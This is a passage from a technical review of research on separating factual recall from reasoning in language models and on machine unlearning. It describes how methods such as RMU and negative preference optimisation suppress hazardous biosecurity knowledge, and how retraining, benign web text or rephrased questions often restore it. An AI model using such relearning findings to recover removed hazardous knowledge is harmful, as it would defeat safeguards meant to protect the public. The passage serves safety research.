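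The 106% on Boolean expressions reflects a gain of only 12 questions out of 250, and Merullo and colleagues' example of an improvement isn't convincing. Asked to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", the edited model correctly answered "False", where the original had answered "True". But the edited model grouped the terms in the wrong order and evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, and the two mistakes cancelled out.

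The remaining evidence shows only that, in one fairly small model, removing memorised material harms factual recall more than logic. It doesn't include an intervention that harms logic more than recall. Logic could still depend on some of the same components as factual recall, but to a lesser degree.

### Looking for the reverse pattern

An edit that destroyed logic but spared factual recall would settle much of this, preferably if made to another copy of the same model. Several studies come close, but they usually remove mathematical ability, which the curvature edit also damaged.

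Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted whole layers from language models and then repaired the join with a little fine-tuning. The Llama-2 models could lose roughly 45–55% of their layers before their MMLU scores collapsed, whereas removing any layers harmed performance on GSM8K. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also reports sharp drops on GSM8K after removing middle or deep layers from newer models. An MMLU answer is a single letter, but a GSM8K answer requires a chain of correct steps, which magnifies small amounts of damage. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without error in 82% of cases, compared with 36% at 95% per step. The difference in scores therefore doesn't establish Gromov and colleagues' suggestion that early layers store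 facts and deep ones reason.

*Math Neurosurgery* (2024) used a more precise method, switching off weights that mattered for mathematics and not for other material. This almost eliminated performance on a mathematics benchmark and left scores on MMLU and a reading test largely unchanged. The researchers had used those same two tests to decide which weights to leave alone, so the stable scores are partly a result of how they chose the weights. The experiment still shows that some small set of weights is needed for mathematics and not for answering MMLU questions.

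The closest result to the reverse of the TriviaQA one comes from *retrieval heads*, components that copy information from earlier in the text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), researchers switched them off in a 7-billion-weight Mistral model. This made little difference when the model answered directly, presumably from memory. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it did significantly worse, probably because it had to refer back to the previous step each time. Together with the curvature edit, this is decent evidence that remembering facts and using earlier text are separable abilities. It is weaker evidence about logic, since even a person who reasons well would struggle with a long proof if they couldn't reread their own working.

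One study, *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025), does claim the full double dissociation. Fartale and colleagues identified components of Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in either recall or reasoning tasks, then disabled them. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling the reasoning components lowered recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so the main effects amount to four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions, such as which continent Paris is in, also look easy to answer from memory. Fartale and colleagues conclude that reasoning happens in the deeper layers, but the layers they consistently classified as specialised for it were 1, 2 and 18 out of 28.

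Nobody has yet convincingly shown a model losing logic while keeping its facts. Larger experiments have found double dissociations between other abilities. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and disrupted them. Disrupting neurons for language tasks lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. Disrupting neurons for formal reasoning lowered accuracy by 32.0% within that domain and 3.0% outside it. They didn't include factual recall as a domain, so the most relevant comparison here, between reasoning and factual recall, is still missing.

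### Why arithmetic suffered with the facts

Han and colleagues' results also make it less clear that arithmetic and logic are separate. In their models, arithmetic, logic and computer code drew on overlapping neurons and grouped together as formal reasoning, whereas Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic behaved more like factual recall. These findings are compatible if arithmetic shares some mechanisms with logic but also needs something else, which the curvature edit removed. The low overlap between tasks leaves this possible, since even tasks within one domain shared an average of only 12.9% of their most important neurons.

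The extra ingredient could be memory, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers to add and a model with 7 billion weights could store the answers. It could also be a real procedure that needs precise directions which little other text uses. Merullo and colleagues mention both possibilities and leave the question open. The papers they cite also disagree. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) describe models as relying on a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, while Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue for something much closer to an algorithm in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

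Arithmetic problems, like memorised passages, activated the low-curvature components more strongly than ordinary text did, but we would expect this under either explanation. The sheep problem is only one example, but it is slight evidence for a procedure, because 220 is wrong only in its tens digit and a model is unlikely to have memorised the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as a single item.

Changing the data used to measure curvature might show whether the model has a general procedure for addition or has memorised sums separately. If it has a general procedure, measuring curvature on text full of sums should move that procedure towards the top of the ranking, and the edit should then spare it. Thousands of separately memorised sums would each still have their own direction and stay near the bottom. Bernstein and colleagues' results show that the choice of data can matter this much, but Merullo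 and colleagues don't report trying this.

### Reasoning scores after unlearning a subject

The curvature edit removed whatever the model rarely used. A more practical test is to unlearn a particular subject and then measure reasoning, and the results vary greatly between unlearning methods.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, used two methods to make Qwen2.5-14B unlearn biosecurity texts. On GSM8K maths problems, the model scored 90% after RMU, so it lost at most 10 points, but 0% after negative preference optimisation. The two versions had forgotten similar amounts, scoring 32% and 36% on the WMDP questions, and had similar MMLU scores of 76% and 72%.

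The model that scored zero had probably lost the ability to write a usable answer rather than all mathematical reasoning. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test of mathematical problems, the same model scored 51%, compared with 53% after RMU. In a parallel experiment on Llama-3-8B, negative preference optimisation made a model answer a virology question by repeating "@nate".

Unlearning can sharply lower GSM8K scores even when the target has nothing to do with mathematics. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), gradient ascent on TOFU's invented authors removed almost all of a model's ability on GSM8K, with or without a retain term. RMU left it with 47.1%. Solving GSM8K problems doesn't require knowledge of these fictional authors, so the collapse must come from the method.

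Models trained to write out a long reasoning trace before answering are a harder test. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two of these, made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They also developed R²MU, a variant that scrambles activations on reasoning traces about the hazardous subject as well as on texts about it. R²MU adds a term to protect reasoning, which keeps activations on worked mathematics problems close to those of the original model. The table gives scores in per cent. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 test mathematics, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions.

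| Model | WMDP | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, original | 61.8 | 86.0 | 33.3 | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| RMU | 30.7 | 86.4 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| R²MU without the mathematics term | 32.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| R²MU | 30.9 | 84.2 | 33.3 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-14B, original | 75.7 | 93.8 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 30.6 | 72.9 | 33.3 | 40.5 | 68.2 |
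| R²MU without the mathematics term | 31.0 | 26.2 | 6.7 | 17.7 | 68.2 |
| R²MU | 30.7 | 91.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 |

RMU hardly affected the smaller model's reasoning but lowered the larger one's MATH-500 score by 21 points. The AIME figures are less reliable, since that test has only 30 problems. MMLU would have been a poor guide to these changes in reasoning, because it fell further in the model that kept its reasoning and barely differed between the versions of Llama-8B that could do mathematics and the one that scored zero.

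With the mathematics term, the larger model recovered nearly all of its losses, and its WMDP score did not change. Had the losses persisted, they would have been good evidence that biology and mathematics are entangled. The GPQA score also recovered, although the protected problems were mathematical. This suggests that RMU had disturbed something used in reasoning generally, and that a change to the weights can block the hazardous answers without disturbing it.

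The zeros again look like failures to produce an answer, because GPQA has four options per question and a model that reasoned badly but still picked a letter would score about 25%. Negative preference optimisation also reduced Qwen-14B's scores to zero on all three reasoning tests. For R²MU without the mathematics term, a likely cause is that reasoning traces about viruses are full of phrases such as "Okay, so" and "Wait", which appear in reasoning about any subject. Scrambling activations on those traces may train the model to break down whenever it starts to reason.

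Later work is less favourable to R²MU. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested it on models that also process images, which often repeated "wait" or "thinking" without making progress. Every method it tested that changes the weights reduced general reasoning, and it concludes that such damage is inevitable. Wang and colleagues' results make that hard to accept as a general rule, but they cover only two models and come from the developers of R²MU.

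*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested how R²MU models reason about the subject they were trained to forget, in this case fictional authors. The reasoning collapsed on 95–100% of those prompts, typically into a loop that never reached an answer. If the hazardous-knowledge models behave similarly, their good mathematics scores show that the breakdown is confined to certain prompts, but don't show whether the knowledge is gone. Wang and colleagues' own data suggest that ordinary RMU leaves some of it behind. After RMU, 19.7% of Llama-8B's reasoning traces on WMDP questions still contained relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right answer, even though its final answers were little better than guesses.

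## Testing whether removed facts are still in the weights

After unlearning, a model can still hold knowledge in its weights even if its reasoning shows no trace of it. To test for this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and checked whether the others came back. When the facts were from the model's main training, most of the others came back, whichever unlearning method they used.

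### What it means to remove a fact

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. In a hypothetical second world, it was founded in 1949 and everything else is the same. Researchers in both worlds train the same kind of model and then make it unlearn the year. If unlearning removes the fact, the two sets of weights may still differ because training is partly random, but an observer could not tell from the weights which world they came from.

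In symbols, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal requires

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta)) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is the *mutual information*, or how much the unlearned weights reveal about the answer, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If both years are equally likely beforehand, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If someone could work out the year from the weights correctly 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the weights would carry 0.53 bits about the answer.

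A model does not meet this definition if its weights still contain the year the WHO was founded but it refuses to give it. Nor does a model that gives 1948 a suspiciously low probability, because an observer could infer the answer from that. Gradient ascent can easily push the probability too low. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, so it doesn't cover the fact that the WHO is less than a million years old.

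If the weights determine which answer a little training will restore, they still contain that answer, and by this definition the fact is still there. A model that seems to have lost a fact but kept a gap that only the correct answer fits is therefore not a counterexample.

### Retraining on independent facts

Measuring the mutual information directly would mean training many models on alternative histories. Earlier researchers more often retrained an unlearned model on the forgotten material and recorded how quickly the facts returned. Deeb and Roger point out that this test lacks a reliable baseline. If a fact returns after some training, the model may have recovered it from its weights or learned it again.

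The test avoids this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another. Knowing the year of one historical event, for example, doesn't help anyone guess the exact year of an unrelated one. Each dataset has five groups of 157 questions. The model unlearns all five, is retrained on four of them (628 questions), and is then tested on the fifth. Retraining can make the model answer such questions again, but it can't supply the answers to the fifth group. If the model gets those right, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

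Deeb and Roger applied this test mainly to Llama-3-8B, with four datasets:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- MMLU questions, sorted into subject groups with little information in common
- WMDP questions, without duplicates or questions that test skills
- birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning

The researchers tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so the result didn't depend on a format the model had seen during unlearning. For the main comparison, they chose unlearning strengths that lowered accuracy on the retained questions by at most 5% of its original value.

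They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

The original model is also retrained, so any benefit from practising the question format cancels out. For the three datasets of real facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

This figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it counts correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on questions with four options. An unlearned model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, which would count as a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which restores 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing. The scores also have a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

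Stronger unlearning did not change the result much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the historical years. Facts often returned even when the unlearning objective had no retain term to protect other abilities. Protecting those abilities therefore can't be the main reason the facts survived.

### Checking the test itself

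The test is useful only if it detects hidden knowledge and doesn't detect knowledge that isn't there. Deeb and Roger checked both with the invented birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and retrained it on four of the five groups. Its accuracy on the fifth never rose above 31.2%, so learning some birthdays gave it little or no help with the rest.

For the opposite check, they built a model that was certain to contain the answers. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so unlearning could hide the information stored in the first half but not remove it. They made the hiding as selective as they could by also training the model to keep answering questions about other invented people. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays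 and was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%.

The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If unlearning suppressed each fact in a different way or in a different layer, retraining the model on some of the facts might not restore the others. A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that the facts were suppressed, but a low one is only weak evidence that they were removed. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because training on one part of a skill usually improves the rest.

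### Why fine-tuned facts behaved differently

When gradient ascent and training on wrong answers could change the whole model, the invented birthdays mostly stayed forgotten. The recovery rate was below 35%, not far from what guessing would produce if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. After RMU, the recovery rate remained high.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. Another possible explanation is the amount of practice. The year of a famous event appears in many documents and wordings during a model's main training, but the birthdays appeared only in a short fine-tuning run. In Bullinaria's small networks, the patterns learned first and best also survived the most damage. Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

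Experiments on facts taught by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more thorough than it is. This concern applies to TOFU, whose facts about invented authors are taught this way, and to much of the research that uses it.

### Why linear probes missed the knowledge

Before this test existed, the strongest evidence RMU's developers offered for removal came from *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer of Zephyr and Yi models unlearned with CUT, the forerunner of RMU. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues later reported much the same for RMU.

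However, a probe reads activations, so it can miss facts that are still in the weights. RMU scrambles the activations at an early layer, so later layers never compute the answer, even if their weights would have produced it from a normal input.

Deeb and Roger add that probes fail on RMU models from which specially written prompts can still extract knowledge. They also retrained the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released, which restored most of its lost accuracy. A probe can show that information is present but not that it is absent. When a probe fails, the information may still be in weights that the prompt never activates, or in activations that a weighted sum is too simple to decode.

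### Recovery from unrelated text

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that unlearned knowledge can return even without retraining on questions of the same kind. They used Wikipedia articles to make Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B unlearn general biology, then trained the models on ordinary web text. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, on MMLU's biology-related subjects.

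| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 64.6 | 7.4 | 64.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 64.6 | 9.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 69.6 | 11.7 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 69.6 | 13.6 | 69.5 |

The models that had unlearned the WMDP subjects recovered in the same way. General web text contains some biology, so this experiment doesn't rule out new learning as strictly as Deeb and Roger's does. But brief training on such text is unlikely to teach a model ten subjects from scratch and bring three of the four scores within two points of their original values.

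The scores after unlearning also point to suppression. A model that knew no biology but still picked an answer would get about 25%, and all four models scored far below that because they usually failed to answer. After RMU, Zephyr answered only about a quarter of the questions, and it got 39% of those right. After LLMU, Llama answered about a fifth and got 57% right. The answered questions may have been easier, but a model that knew no biology wouldn't do that well. Asking the questions differently, for example in another language, roughly tripled the scores.

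LLMU in particular also did a lot of damage to general abilities. Unlearning the WMDP subjects lowered Llama's MMLU score from 65.1% to 51.2% and its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17. Unlearning biology raised Zephyr's perplexity on web text from 7.9 to about two billion. Random guessing among the tokens in its vocabulary would give a perplexity in the tens of thousands, so the model was giving high probability to the wrong tokens. Yet the same model got 64.7% on biology after further training, which suggests that unlearning may remove very little of a model's knowledge even when it seems to have destroyed the model.

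### Shared wording as the trigger

*Benign relearning* is the return of forgotten material after training on harmless text. In an earlier benchmark, text close to the forgotten subject brought back more than distant text did, which suggested that relearning depends on topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* traces much of that difference to unequal amounts of training. When it gave each kind of text the same number of training steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text brought back about as much as descriptions of the characters did.

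The study then compared the effects of topic and sentence structure in retraining, using TOFU's invented authors. The target questions asked for the full name of a forgotten author, such as one born in Kuwait City in 1956. One retraining set contained other questions about the same people, such as where they were born. The other contained similarly worded questions that asked for the full names of different authors. At one strength of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the same people never restored the forgotten names, while retraining on the similarly worded questions restored them quickly.

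This is surprising because the questions about the same people contained the missing names. They even linked the author's name to Kuwait City, though the name was in the question and the city was in the answer. The similarly worded questions contained none of the missing names, so the names must have come from the model's weights.

Wording is a weaker explanation elsewhere. The study's main measure of similarity counts how many characters must change to turn one sentence into another, and by this measure the "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text was about as close to the Harry Potter questions as the other texts were. But the placeholder text shares no sentence structure with English questions, and training on it still worked, which suggests that almost any training can undo some forms of unlearning. The main experiments also used facts learned through fine-tuning, which may behave differently from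 facts learned in main training.

The study proposes paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning, a remedy that made the forgotten facts harder to bring back. Other recent work supports the diagnosis behind this remedy. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested models on paraphrases that had not been used during unlearning. Gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and a related method mostly suppressed only the phrasings used in training, and 77–87% of the models they produced still showed knowledge of the forgotten facts. Methods that edited the weights more directly extended the forgetting to new phrasings, but also damaged knowledge that the models were supposed to keep. Likewise, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* used a wider range of questions and found that every method it tested had caused less forgetting than the older test suggested.

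### Removing only what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang (2025) believe, in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, that unlearning fails because it changes the wrong part of the model. Suppose we train a model not to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It could forget which city is the capital, but it could also forget what "capital" means, or that an answer should follow "is". Gradient ascent weakens all of these. Later training on almost any other text restores the general abilities, and the model can then recall the fact again.

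Researchers measured how strongly unlearning one fact disrupts other sentences in a small Llama model by comparing the weight changes that each sentence would produce. Unlearning that Paris is the capital of France disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it disrupted the target sentence. It disrupted the German version of the target 54% as strongly, and the Portuguese version 4%. So the method affected a different fact in similar words more than the same fact in another language.

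Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, tries to filter out the general parts. In each layer that it edits, the change to a weight matrix comes from multiplying the incoming activations by the gradients at the output. CIR finds the directions $p_1, \dots, p_k$ that account for most of the variation in the activations across the forget set, and removes them from each activation $a$ after subtracting the part that lies along the average activation:

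$$a_{\text{pure}} = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a \cdot p_i)\, p_i.$$

CIR does the same to the gradients, then computes the weight change from what is left. Ronchetti used the same kind of projection to protect harmless questions. CIR finds its directions in the forget set itself, assuming that whatever many of the facts share isn't specific to any of them.

Sondej and Yang stopped unlearning as soon as the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Rival methods achieved almost nothing within that limit, so the researchers allowed them a rise of 3%. After retraining on other facts, the reduction in accuracy from their own method, CIR, was still 80 times as large as the best rival's on the WMDP biology questions and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. These ratios are high partly because the rivals barely lowered accuracy. If a rival lowered it by half a point, for example, a 40-point reduction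 would be 80 times as large.

Fifty unlearning runs support their explanation more directly. Retraining could reverse forgetting that occurred after the loss passed the 0.1% mark, but it usually left earlier forgetting in place. Sondej and Yang found this threshold by trial and error, so it may not apply to other models. They also use it to explain Deeb and Roger's result, but they mistakenly describe Deeb and Roger's 5% limit as a limit on the rise in loss. It applied to the drop in accuracy on retained questions, which is not comparable. The explanation may still be right, since a 5% drop in accuracy probably involves much more disruption than CIR allows.

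### Newer evidence of durable forgetting

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) give clearer figures in *RepSelect*, a successor to CIR that weakens the most common directions in the forget set's gradients before changing the weights. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn 189 facts from the WMDP biology questions, retrained it on about half of those facts, and measured the average probability it gave the correct answer tokens for the rest.

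| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

The model's MMLU score hardly changed, going from 64.0% to 63.8%. All the methods were held to the same strict limit on general damage, which explains why negative preference optimisation removed so little in the first place. The difference was smaller when the model had to write out its answers. After retraining, the RepSelect model's answers contained 16.9% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 28.3% for the original model. A model that had never learned the facts would also get some of the words right, but the comparison didn't include one.

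Sondej and colleagues also looked at where each method changes the weights. In Llama, the 50 directions that varied most on the forget set also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on harmless biology text. Some of these directions corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", or to common words such as "the", while the rarer directions responded to narrow details. Among the directions they examined, ordinary retraining made 34% of its changes in the 50 most common, and the older unlearning methods made 33–41% of theirs there, so retraining readily undid the unlearning. RepSelect made only about 6% of its changes there.

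A short proof makes the idea more precise. Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be the strengths of the directions in the forget set's gradient, and suppose that unlearning avoids the first $k$ of them completely. If retraining changes the weights in proportion to the same gradient, the share of its change that can interfere with the unlearning is

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

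With strengths of 10, 5, 1 and 1 and $k = 2$, this share is $2/127$, or 1.6%.

The proof explains why retraining might fail to bring back facts, but it doesn't show that the facts are gone. A method could in principle pass the retraining test by suppressing knowledge in a place that retraining seldom reaches. Sondej and colleagues partly address this by confining retraining to the less common directions, which raised the answer probability only to 2.7%. That result makes simple concealment less likely, but by Deeb and Roger's definition, facts are removed only if no method can extract the answers.

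The most thorough forgetting also damaged general knowledge. When Sondej and colleagues relaxed the limit on general damage in steps, the answer probability after retraining fell from 7.7% at the strictest setting to 0.5% at the loosest. The MMLU score, originally 71.3%, stayed within three points of that at the stricter settings but dropped to 49.4% at the loosest. This could mean that the last traces of the facts rely on some of the same mechanisms as general knowledge, or that the method becomes imprecise when the limit is too loose. The loosest setting may also have lowered the answer probability more than removal requires, because a model that had never learned the facts would still give the correct tokens some probability.

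*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) includes the missing comparison, with a model trained only on the retain set. It modifies unlearning methods to update each weight matrix as a whole, whereas ordinary training adjusts the entries separately. After unlearning, the study retrained the models on a tenth of the forget set and measured how short a prompt would make them reproduce a forgotten answer. With negative preference optimisation, this update kept the model close to the comparison model throughout. That is good evidence of durable forgetting, but such a comparison is practical only when researchers have taught the model the material separately, and Deeb and Roger found that facts taught this way are easier to remove.

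Researchers still disagree about why most unlearning is so easy to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also emphasises the minor components of a model's representations, but calls the underlying mechanism "poorly understood". Researchers can observe the mechanism more directly in networks small enough to analyse part by part.

### Access and storage

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients who can no longer produce something they used to know. In 1979 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a man who couldn't read many words aloud but could often tell what kind of thing they referred to. Spoken hints helped him, and he might fail to read a word one time and succeed another. Warrington and Shallice concluded that he still had the knowledge but couldn't reliably reach it from the written word. They distinguished this *access deficit* from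 a *storage deficit*, in which the knowledge is damaged. A patient with a storage deficit should fail on the same items each time, and hints should help little.

By these signs, most unlearned models have an access deficit. They fail on one phrasing of a question and succeed on another, and practice with unrelated facts helps them. Sondej and Yang found another sign while developing CIR. One training objective they tried strongly prevented the model from recalling an answer, but the model could still recognise it in a list. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues looks more like a storage deficit, since it deleted parts of the weights and affected rare facts most. Ease of recovery would be a better guide than either of these signs.

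Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza criticized this distinction in 1993, arguing that these signs don't follow from any worked-out theory of how the brain stores or retrieves knowledge. A person whose stored knowledge is partly damaged might also give inconsistent answers and benefit from hints. The objection has less force for language models, because researchers don't have to rely on such signs. They can retrain a copy of the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. If those other facts come back, the weights must have stored them.

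The RMU results therefore show that Zephyr can still answer most other questions after losing access to hazardous biology, but they don't show that it could do so without the weights that store that biology. When the model works on an algebra problem, RMU's block on hazardous biology is mostly inactive, so the model can still use any weights that also store its knowledge of viruses.

If RepSelect removed the facts from the weights, its results are better evidence that stored knowledge is separable, because the model lost the answers and kept its general knowledge. But 189 facts are a tiny part of a model's knowledge of biology. The result suggests that individual facts can be removed with little damage. It is harder to believe that a model could lose the whole subject and still reason as well as before.

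## Watching suppression happen in small networks

Retraining can show that a fact is still in a model's weights, but not how unlearning hid it. Three studies from 2026 looked at very small networks, where researchers can choose the information and trace the weights that carry it. These studies also help test whether a model that loses one ability and keeps another intact must represent the two separately, as the experiments so far seem to suggest.

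### Two features on one axis

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to compress 16 numbers into four and then reconstruct all 16. Each number represents a feature of the input. It is zero 90% of the time, when the feature is absent, and otherwise lies between 0.2 and 1. With four dimensions for 16 features, some features have to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had found that similar networks sometimes represent two features as opposite directions along one axis. This works when features are rare, because the two seldom occur together, so a positive value usually indicates one feature and a negative value the other.

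Samanta and colleagues imposed this arrangement on two features, A and B. They first asked whether a linear edit, which multiplies the hidden numbers by a matrix, could remove B without harming A.

An illustration with made-up numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose B points along $(1, 0)$ and A along $(0.8, 0.6)$, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes B, but it also shrinks A to $(0, 0.6)$, which is 60% of its original length. A better matrix removes B and preserves A exactly:

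$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4/3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

But this matrix also stretches $(0, 1)$ to 1.67 times its length, so it amplifies anything else the network represents in that direction. For two directions with cosine $\rho$, Samanta and colleagues prove that the greatest amplification is at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This bound is 1.67 for a cosine of 0.8 and 7.1 for 0.99. If A and B lie on one axis, A is a multiple of B, so any matrix that sends B to zero also sends A to zero.

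In 30 networks with A and B at opposite ends of an axis, removing that axis raised the mean squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. A network that always output zero for A would have an error of about 0.041, so the edited networks' output for A was no longer useful.

### Silencing B and restoring it

The network computes each output by taking a weighted sum of the hidden numbers, with separate weights for each output, and adding a constant called a *bias*. It then replaces any negative result with zero, which makes the outputs nonlinear. Suppose A and B from the illustration share one axis, so the hidden value is $h = x_A - x_B$. A's output is $\max(0, h)$ and B's is $\max(0, -h + b)$, where $b$ is B's bias.

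| Input | $h$ | A's output | B's output, $b = 0$ | B's output, $b = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A, at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B, at 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Lowering the bias to −1 eliminates B's output and leaves A's unchanged. The hidden value still encodes B, so raising the bias to 0 restores the detector.

The trained networks behaved similarly. Samanta and colleagues penalised any output for B while holding the hidden layer fixed. The AUC for detecting B from its output fell from 0.853 to 0.504, about chance, and the error on A did not change. Restoring only B's old bias raised the AUC to 0.820, while restoring only its old weights raised it to just 0.557.

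A was certain to survive, because the hidden layer could not change and the outputs share no weights with one another. The result is still a counterexample to inferring separate representations from behaviour, because the outputs show a perfect dissociation between two features that share their entire axis. In a larger set of networks, the AUC was almost the same whether A and B lay on one axis or at right angles. After suppression it was 0.505 on one axis and 0.504 at right angles, and after restoring the bias it was 0.815 and 0.811. It was therefore not possible to tell from B's suppression or recovery whether the two features shared a direction.

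The recovery was only partial. With a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored detector caught 37% of the inputs that contained B. Changing the bias moves all of B's scores by the same amount, so it can expose a ranking hidden below zero but can't improve that ranking. The detector also can't tell some inputs apart, because A alone at 0.3 gives the same hidden value as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3.

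Higher output for B doesn't always mean recovery. Samanta and colleagues also tested removing the minus sign from B's negative scores instead of replacing them with zero. B's output rose, but the AUC was only 0.159 because the output was now higher for A than for B. In the illustration with $b = -1$, the outputs would be 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. A recovery test therefore has to include cases where the forgotten item is absent.

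The effect of restoring the bias also depended on the network's design. In networks with one more trainable layer, restoring the bias raised the AUC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In networks with a smoother output function that doesn't cut scores off at zero, suppression reduced B's output to about a twentieth of its size, but the AUC stayed at 0.851 without any repair.

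### How training the other outputs weakens B

Samanta and colleagues next took the 30 suppressed networks and let the hidden layer, which had been fixed until then, change during training. They applied the loss only to the 15 outputs other than B's, so nothing directly rewarded the network for forgetting B. Still, B's contribution to the hidden layer shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025, and a linear probe's AUC for detecting B fell from 0.867 to 0.508. When they repeated the training with B absent from every input, its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2.

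B weakened because it interfered with the other features. They occurred independently of B, so B's contribution could not help to predict them and only added noise. If $v$ is the direction that B adds to the hidden layer, the average error on the other outputs is, under simplifying assumptions,

$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^{\top} H v.$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B, $n$ is the number of outputs, and $H$ describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each hidden direction. The second term is never negative, so training can lower the error by shrinking $v$ along the directions the other outputs respond to.

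Training on a retain set could weaken forgotten knowledge in the same way, but only if the retain texts activate that knowledge and it doesn't help predict them. If reasoning used virology, training on reasoning would tend to preserve virology.

A faint trace of B remained even after this weakening. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still detected B with an AUC of 0.718. Adding a little random noise to the hidden layer reduced that to 0.506, which is close to chance.

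### Retraining on unrelated clauses

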